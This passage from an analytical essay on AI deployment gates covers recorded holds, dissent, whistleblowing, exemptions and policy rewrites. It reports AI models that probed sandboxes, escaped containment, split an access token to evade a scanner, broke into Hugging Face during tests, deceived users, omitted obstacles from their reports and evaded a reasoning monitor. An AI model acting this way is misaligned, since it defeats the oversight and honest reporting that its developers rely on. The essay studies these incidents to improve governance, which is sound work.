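Outside members often know less than employees, and this is the most common objection to including them. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At Thiokol, the people who understood the O-rings best were employees, and a panel of visiting professors might never have heard of how the rubber behaved in the cold. But familiarity also makes people miss things. No one brought the undamaged flights into the comparison until a commission made up largely of outsiders did, though the commission had the advantages of hindsight and of not having approved any of those flights.

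In the invented example at the start of this section, the outsider sees 40% of the flaws, so she probably needs better access more than courage. A panel can also combine insiders, who explain the results, with at least one outsider whose hold only the board can lift. Experiments with fresh decision makers had mixed results, but they are still a reason to show the outsider the raw evidence before she hears from the team.

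Outside review also takes time. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, while developers release models every few weeks. If an evaluator can start only once the model is finished, the company has to delay the launch or give her three days, as Apollo had with Astra. Embedded evaluators can avoid much of this delay because they work during training, and a tester who already knows the developer's systems needs less time with each new version, but some delay would remain. If a serious failure is 100 times as bad as a delay, as assumed earlier, a review that delays every launch is worthwhile if it prevents more than one serious failure in 100 launches. Such a review may be reasonable for a model near a Critical threshold, but it wastes time on a minor update to a translation tool.

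The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders may be captured. An outsider who depends on the company for her next contract may be no more willing to object than an employee. Bond ratings provide a natural experiment, because Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during those years, and that the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged the companies.

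An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the company it assesses for access. Transluce accepts no payment, but it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access to grant. An evaluator whose reputation rests on seeing unreleased models has a reason to want to be invited back. Its staff may also hope for jobs at the companies they assess, or a company may try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's rules for the pilots, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address some of these problems.

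Gujarat's remedy was to stop plants from choosing their own auditors. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls could assign evaluators, fix their fees and guarantee them a minimum level of access, so that no group would lose its next assignment over a harsh report. Because only a handful of groups are qualified and each has its own speciality, the assignment could not be fully random, and the repeat checks would often fall to a competitor of the original evaluator. That competitor would have little reason to overlook faults, though it would have its own reasons to find them.

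## Recording holds, dissents and overrides, and checking the gate against its record

Even a well-paid, well-informed evaluator can't affect a launch decision if her warning doesn't reach the people making it. The night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers clearly recommended against launching, but neither Aldrich nor Moore, the senior NASA managers responsible for the launch decision, heard about it. A recorded hold is a short document that stops a launch and stays attached to the decision, so anyone who wants to launch has to respond to it. After a few years, people can also use the collected holds to check whether the gate works.

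### What goes in the record

The example below is invented. It returns to the company that had run 120 of its 200 required hours of attack tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant 4, build 4.0.17, with misuse filter version 9 |
| Verdict | Hold, 3 March (launch planned for 10 March) |
| Failed requirement | 200 hours of outside attack tests, with no serious flaw left open |
| Evidence | Test log shows 120 hours. Splitting a request across two messages got past the filter in 14 of 40 tries |
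| Dissents | One reviewer of five would pass the system, because the attack needs an account with a verified identity |
| What would lift the hold | The other 80 hours, run on the build that will ship, and at most 1 success in 200 repeats of the attack |
| Who may lift it | The panel, by recorded vote |
| Override | None. Anyone who overrides must give a name, a date, the reason and the risk accepted, and sign |

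The record should include the build number because the team will change the system while repairing the flaw, and a test of build 4.0.17 may show little about build 4.0.20. It should also quote the failed requirement word for word. At NASA, each review compared the latest damage with earlier damage, and reviewers lost track of the requirement the joint had failed to meet.

If the hold comes with terms for lifting it, the engineers know what to fix and the reviewers can't keep adding demands. In the example, one success in 200 tries would mean, with 95% confidence, that the attack works less than about 2.4% of the time. The record also has to name who may lift the hold, since Mulloy could waive the launch constraint he had imposed himself.

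An override needs a reason that addresses the evidence. For example, "We accept a known way past the filter because a rival launches on Thursday" is a legitimate entry if it is true. Few executives would want to sign that, and the requirement is partly meant to create this reluctance.

### What happens if nobody signs

A company can let a system launch unless somebody holds it, or it can forbid the launch until somebody signs a pass. The two rules give the same result when every reviewer attends, reads everything and says what she thinks. But if the chair is ill, the results arrive late or an email gets lost, the system launches under the first rule and waits under the second.

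The second rule also makes doubt easier to express, because a reviewer who says she isn't ready to sign risks less than one who orders a stop. This lowers D, the personal downside of holding in the earlier model. The rule puts the burden of proof on the team too, because a blank signature line counts as a no.

OpenAI's worry about a panel that "filibusters" applies here, since reviewers could block a launch by never signing. A deadline solves this by sending the case to the decision owner if the panel has not voted by a set day. She must sign in her own name, with the panel's line left empty.

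OpenAI adopted a default of this kind for research in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious monitoring alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But a written default works only if the mechanism for carrying it out works. A month later, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed when a research model got out of a restricted training environment. At a deployment gate, the release software should refuse to publish an unsigned build, and someone should test this occasionally by trying to publish one.

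### When having to explain a decision improves it

Making people answer for their decisions can make them think harder, but also make them better at making excuses. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people decided than in how things turned out.

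People who know what their audience wants tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed to a position tend to spend their effort defending it.

In most launch reviews, everybody knows what the vice-president wants, and reviewers often write their reasons after the vote. A company could do better by having reviewers write down their reasoning before the discussion, and by telling them, before they see any results, that an auditor or a board committee will read it.

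Later experiments complicate the advice to judge people on their process. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), people made judgements from several cues. Those accountable for their process did better than those accountable for their results when the right answer was a simple sum of the cues, but not when the cues interacted. The cues in a launch decision often interact. For example, a weak filter matters far more on a model that can write working attacks.

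*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer test, in which more than a thousand forecasters made predictions for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better predictions than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. But those held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters held accountable for both got some of each benefit.

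The forecasters learned quickly whether they had been right, but a launch panel may wait years to find out, so it has to be held accountable mostly for its reasoning. Whenever an outcome becomes known, the file should go back to the same reviewers.

### NASA's formal dissent

During Columbia's last flight, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wanted outside help photographing the damaged wing. When managers declined to ask for it, he drafted an email that called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". The accident investigators found that he never sent it.

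NASA now has a procedure for somebody in that position, set out in its *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*. A person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document that lists the facts they agree on, then each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. Management must answer in writing, the answer goes into the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. If time is short, the two sides may present the case orally, but they must write it up afterwards.

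The joint statement of facts is the most useful part for an AI company to copy. The night before Challenger flew, the two sides never agreed on a single list of flights and temperatures. Writing that list would have brought up the undamaged flights. The notice to the second level is also important because it stops a manager from settling the dispute by not acting on it.

The procedure helps only people willing to use it. Rocha could have sent his objection by email but did not. O'Connor and Scolese, who objected to the 2006 shuttle launch, were senior officials with separate reporting lines. A junior evaluator has neither advantage, so a dissent process for her also needs a route that avoids her manager.

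### Reporting channels and retaliation at AI companies

Kelsey Piper (2024), in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that staff leaving OpenAI would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. After the article, OpenAI dropped the terms, which had applied for some years, and released former employees from them. The next month, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts.

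Companies have since written such channels into their policies. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework lets staff report suspected violations.

Part of this became law in California when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

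The act protects only reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, and the act might not protect such communication by an employee in that position. The act also excludes most of a company's staff, such as a salesperson who learns that a customer has switched off a safeguard.

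The EU's whistleblower protection law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year.

### What the law requires companies to write down

The EU code comes closest to requiring a signed pass. Before a developer puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, states the conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how the developer decided to proceed. The developer only has to publish a summary, and only if publishing it helps reduce the risk.

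SB 53 puts more weight on publication. A large developer must publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must release a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can cost it up to $1 million per violation.

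To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI says it will update a model's report if a serious incident or new training undermines the grounds for accepting the risk. It will also consider an update every six months for its most capable models, but sees no need for an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception saves work on a model about to be replaced, but a company that releases models every few weeks could often rely on it.

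Both regimes tie their main reports to models that launch. A company that holds a model and never releases it doesn't have to tell the public about the hold. California does require large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries. The law therefore produces a reasonably good record of the models that passed, but companies choose whether to disclose the holds that would show whether the gate can stop a launch.

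### The model that would not stop

OpenAI disclosed several stops in the summer and autumn of 2026. In the first, it paused its own staff's access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the same model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes two cases in which a model got around restrictions. In an internal test, staff gave the model the task from a public contest, training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's rules asked for a post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one, and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but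 several contestants had already seen it and used the method. In the second case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while its program ran, and explained in its comments that this was to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the old situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Staff then got limited access back.

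This hold was lifted on new evidence, as holds should be. But the severity rating looks lenient. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed, what share the safeguards caught, when the pause began and ended, or who lifted it.

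The post reported no serious circumvention since access returned several weeks earlier. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and assigned oversight of the review to its board's Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that the main driver of the attack was a research model used only inside the company. Public information doesn't establish whether this was the long-running model. Including the model version in each account would have settled the question.

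### The training pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra, which might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened their training environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems.

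Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own post, it named the incident and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that added urgency.

OpenAI gave clearer terms for lifting this stop than it had for the July pause. The largest run would wait while OpenAI did smaller training runs, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company gave no figures for how much evidence would be enough and did not say who would decide. It did report that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models.

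Astra launched in September after OpenAI found its safeguards sufficient. Between the hold and the launch, OpenAI had made a real change by extending the monitoring to every outside session in which the model uses tools. But on 20 September, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models.

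By then Anthropic had also paused some training. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. The pauses may still be sincere, but a company may now gain from announcing a hold, so the holds it chooses to announce may not be typical.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what came after

The next stop became public through a leak on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its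 predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within what it was authorised to do and the other about reporting its own actions.

OpenAI gave up a planned release of its main model while rivals were releasing theirs every few weeks. This is the best public evidence that a frontier developer's gate can stop a finished product close to its launch date.

Outsiders still could not judge the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but pointed out OpenAI had not defined the behaviours it cited. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's also supported it, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company but objected that a private firm should not make such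 a choice alone.

| Field of a recorded hold | Long-running model, July | Training pause, August | GPT-6.1 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Known only by its result in mathematics | Astra named, the largest run not | Named |
| Evidence | Incidents described, no counts | Described in general terms | Two kinds of failure, no scores |
| Failed requirement | None stated | Security and monitoring standards, partly described | A "bar" that OpenAI did not define |
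| Dissents | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What would lift it | Explained afterwards | Explained beforehand, no figures | Not disclosed |
| Who may lift it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI may well have complete internal records of all three. The table covers only what it told the public.

On 26 October OpenAI published safety results for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed, with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) dated 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests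 it was better at evading the monitor that reads its reasoning.

Leaving out known obstacles looks much like the inaccurate reporting that helped stop GPT-6.1. The new model's lapses may have been much milder, and OpenAI did apply what it called its strongest safeguards yet, but it may also have lowered its standard. Readers can't tell, because the card's headline comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had published GPT-6.1's two scores and the pass mark in September, anyone could have compared GPT-6.2's scores with them in November. Mowshowitz is harsher. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly misaligned, and he expects tests to overstate alignment more as models improve, so he takes unchanged scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

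### Testing the gate from its own file

A company that has kept its records for a few years can look for signs that verdicts have come loose from the evidence.

A cluster of scores just above the pass mark is one sign that scores have been nudged. Suppose the mark is 70 and 20 scores fall within two points of it. Without nudging, about half should fall on each side. If 16 of the 20 are at or just above the mark, chance alone would produce a split that favourable about 0.6% of the time. The Gujarat auditors' readings clustered in a similar way, just below the legal limit. A cluster can also form innocently, because a team that fails with 68 may repair the system and come back with 71. An auditor can tell the two apart by using questions nobody has seen to retest the systems that barely passed, since improvements from real repairs should hold up.

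Another check is to compare the evidence on file when the panel imposed each hold with the evidence on file when someone lifted it. If the evidence is the same, someone lifted the hold for a reason other than new evidence. Thiokol's reversal would fail this check. So would a less obvious case, in which the only new document is a memo that reinterprets the old results.

Override rates are harder to interpret. A decision owner who overrides most holds is ignoring the panel's advice, but a rate of zero may mean only that reviewers have learned never to hold a system she wants to launch. Overridden cases also show what happens when a system launches despite the panel's objection. If those systems later fail more often than the ones the panel passed, the panel can tell good systems from bad ones. If they fail equally often, either the panel's holds carry no information or the decision owner overrides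 only the weak ones, and the signed reasons should help to show which.

Comparing verdicts with later incidents can show which systems the panel was wrong to pass, but it shows almost nothing about wrong holds, because a system the panel holds permanently never launches and nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Somebody also has to decide, for each incident, whether the panel could have foreseen it. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any launch verdict, so it counts against OpenAI's control of its research and only indirectly against its deployment gate.

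The most direct way to test a gate is to submit cases known to be bad. Airport security does this with undercover staff. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI company could give its panel the file of an old model whose serious flaw was discovered only after release, with the name and dates changed and the discovery removed. If the file contains the warning signs and the panel passes it, the fault lies in the review. Planting a flaw in a live system would also test the people who test the system. In both cases, somebody outside the panel has to know about the flaw and be able to stop the launch.

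Reviewers may recognise a planted case, especially at a company with only a few big launches a year. Planted cases are harder to spot among updates and small products. A second panel with no launch to decide can also score old files without knowing the original verdict.

### Too few launches

All these checks are limited by the small number of cases. Of the two gates described at the start, Gate A passes 20% of unsafe systems and Gate B, the formality, passes 95%. Suppose each reviews 36 systems in three years, each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and half of the unsafe systems that launch fail in a way that people notice. The chance of three years without a visible failure is then 70% for Gate A and 17% for Gate B. A clean record is therefore only about four times as likely under Gate A, which is too little evidence to settle an argument when people's careers are at stake.

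Known-bad cases work much better because each one tests whether the gate stops what it should. If a reviewer submits five and calls the gate a formality when it stops fewer than three, the test would correctly identify Gate B as a formality 99.9% of the time and wrongly identify Gate A as one about 6% of the time.

Planted cases cannot prove that a gate works well. A panel that stops all five could still be passing as many as 45% of unsafe systems, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Stopping ten out of ten lowers that limit to 26%, and it takes about 30 in a row to bring it below 10%. The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones, and next year's most important flaw may be one nobody has thought to plant.

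Companies could pool their records. A handful of holds at OpenAI is too few to show a pattern, but 60 across the industry would begin to show which kinds of condition companies lift early. The companies would first need common definitions, because one might record as a hold what another records as a scheduling note.

### Lawyers, careful wording and paperwork

A company's lawyers may object to keeping these records. If a system hurts somebody, the victim's lawyer will ask for them, and a signed override of a hold would greatly help the victim's case. This risk is real, but mainly for companies that override good evidence. A company that held a system, fixed it and retested it has a better defence if it kept the records.

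Other fields have found ways to protect candour. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. Hospitals have some evidence that openness need not bring more lawsuits. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits after the hospitals began to admit errors and offer compensation. The study had no comparison group, and an apology to one patient is very different from a memo about a model that millions use. A law that shielded dissents from lawsuits, but not overrides, would keep most of the candour while leaving people who ignored dissents open to lawsuits.

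People also choose their words carefully when they expect strangers to read them. A natural experiment occurred in 1993, when members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found more conformity, but they found better preparation as well and judged that the gain in discipline outweighed the loss from conformity.

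A gate can get much of the benefit of a full record, with fewer of the drawbacks, by recording scores, votes and reasons but not the conversation. Specific fields also help, because it is much harder to write "some residual uncertainty remains" in a field for the number of attacks, out of 40, that succeeded.

The complaint about paperwork deserves more respect than safety staff usually give it. In surgery, a completed checklist has proved little about what happened in the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a short checklist. Ontario then required checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that nearly all hospitals reported using them, but deaths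 fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily be chance. Ontario's hospitals started with fewer deaths to prevent, and the checklists may have worked better where staff wanted them.

A recorded hold could also become a formality, with people typing "none" under dissents a hundred times in a row. A company can keep the form to one page and delete any field that has never affected a decision. Each year, it should also have somebody with no stake in the launches pick a few old records and try to reconstruct each verdict from the evidence cited in the record.

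## Exemptions and rule changes that take a launch outside the gate

A company can record every hold perfectly and still launch an unsafe system if that system never reaches the panel. A team with a doubtful system has more reason to avoid the gate when the gate works well.

Of the two gates compared at the start, Gate A stops 80% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, while Gate B, the formality, stops 5% and 2%. Suppose a team loses 10 units if its launch is held and 1 unit if it argues for an exemption. At Gate B, a team with an unsafe system expects to lose only 0.5 units by going through review, so it doesn't argue. At Gate A it expects to lose 8, so arguing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in eight. A team with a safe system expects to lose only 0.5 units at Gate A, so it goes through review. The exempted systems will therefore tend to be less safe than the rest, even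 if teams only suspect that the testers will find something.

If half of the ten unsafe systems in every 100 get exemptions, five launch without review and Gate A passes one of the other five. Six in ten unsafe systems then launch instead of two in ten, and the ratio of pass rates falls from 4.75 to about 1.6. A decision owner who overrode half of the panel's stops would have the same effect. But the panel's records include overrides and not exempted systems, so an auditor who read only those records would miss the exemptions and still see a gate that stops four in five unsafe systems.

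According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its safety policy in 2026 was that the old policy would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause if a model reached a higher capability threshold. This gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had reached such a threshold.

### Calling the system something else

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its models, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate report. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* reports that critics saw this as a loss of transparency.

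OpenAI had a reasonable case, because it already sold more capable reasoning models, and a weaker model adds little new danger. But the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised that same week, covers every frontier model the company plans to release without giving a measurable test for "frontier". It gives only o1 and o3 as examples, so whoever applies the word decides whether the other rules apply.

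A missing report does not prove that OpenAI skipped the review. Under the framework, OpenAI promises public information only for "major deployments", so it could have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly and published nothing, and outsiders had no way to tell whether it did.

In 2026, critics objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing safety results for it. The safety report that OpenAI published with the GPT-5.4 release covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not Pro, the more capable version.

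OpenAI's framework calls for capability tests at "the highest-capability tier of system settings", since an attacker would choose that tier. If Pro was a setting of the tested model, the tests should have included it, and if it was a different and more capable model, it needed its own assessment. OpenAI may have done either privately. The framework also lets the company reuse safeguards across launches, which could be a defence because a Pro version is usually a similar model that spends more computing power on each answer. But results for the weaker version can't show how dangerous the stronger one is.

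Lawmakers have tried to settle such arguments with compute thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A team can't easily argue its way past a threshold like these, but training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a Pro mode can make a model more capable with no extra training. A compute threshold works better as a minimum, so that everything above it goes through the gate, along with anything below it that may be dangerous according to tests or experts.

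### Using the system before anyone reviews it for release

A company can get much of a model's value before release by using it to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. A gate that applies only to release doesn't cover any of this use. This can even make the release verdict more likely to follow the evidence, because the company loses less from a hold when its own staff can keep using the model. But the risk has then moved inside the company, where outsiders see less of it.

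Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026 that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one.

The companies' statements support part of his warning. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models had broken into three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. These were tests, so they don't show how carefully staff use new models in everyday work.

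Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so testers have a good reason to switch them off, but they have no good reason to switch off the model's isolation and monitoring. Yet in August OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest, including staff use of frontier models.

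OpenAI's framework already covered "significant agents deployed only internally" if they were a substantial advance in capability. But a model under test has not yet been deployed, even internally, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

OpenAI added an earlier gate with Astra. On launch day, it listed among its precautions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" of Astra and similar models, meaning that a model has to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release.

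This is an improvement because it puts a hold before the company starts to depend on the model. However, the launch-day summary doesn't give a pass mark or name the person who can lift the block. The tests can also miss problems. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in July had shown its new kinds of failure only after staff started using it. A gate for internal use should therefore work like a staged release, starting with few users and few tools and requiring another review before adding more of either.

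Anthropic relies more on disclosure. Version 3.0 of its policy requires it to discuss an internal model publicly within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. GovAI welcomed the coverage of internal models, but staff may have used a model for a month or more before outsiders read about it, and the rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to review that use first.

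### Anthropic's promise to pause

The third way around a gate is to change the rule that a system is about to fail. The most disputed example is Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic described its policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but the promise always had an exception. The first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also urge the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and according to GovAI, many people thought the promise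 was binding.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Strongest safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments, with the exit | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
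| Safety goals | Binding requirements at each level | A public roadmap that is "not hard commitments" |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protection is worse than theirs.

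In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz pointed out that this list omits the most likely situation, in which a strong rival has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead. He presumed that the company would then go ahead. He also objected that Anthropic judges whether its own argument is strong, and concluded, "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here."

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on deployment plans. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. But outside the two situations, no result requires any of these people to order a hold, because the company has removed the standard that could have required one.

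### Were Anthropic's reasons good?

Anthropic's main reason was that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to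 build. A RAND report had called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The last of these reasons is the best argument for the change, because a company that keeps a rule it cannot meet will eventually break it. Ambiguity is a weaker argument, because unclear thresholds are a reason to write better ones. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it had applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it could have continued to do so.

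Whether the main reason holds depends on how long a pause would last. In August, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it still released Astra in September. A company can evidently survive a short pause alone, though this shows little about a year-long pause. Anthropic later delayed part of a model's training, which shows that it can still stop without having promised to. But it now decides whether to stop when the launch is already close.

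GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have embarrassed the company. They also worried that other developers would weaken their rules without offering the same reports in return.

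### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI wrote its exit into the main text of its framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require less of its own models. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then lower its safeguards only within three limits:

- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
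- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The second limit is the most useful, because it prevents a quiet change. The third is weaker than it sounds, because it ties OpenAI's standard to that of its most careless rival. If that rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may weaken its own, as long as they remain slightly more protective.

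Whether the first limit protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. If criminals might misuse the models, releasing a second equally weak one may add very little risk, because they already have the rival's. If the models might act harmfully on their own, each is a separate source of accidents. For example, if each model independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, releasing the second raises the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from 5% to 9.75%. The clause is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for misaligned models, but OpenAI applies it to both.

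The framework also takes rivals into account in a less visible place. When the safety panel judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the risk that other companies' models already create. None of the three limits applies to this instruction, so a panel could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival and treat this as an ordinary judgement, with no public acknowledgement.

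### Writing the standard while the model waits

Astra tested another part of OpenAI's rules. At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

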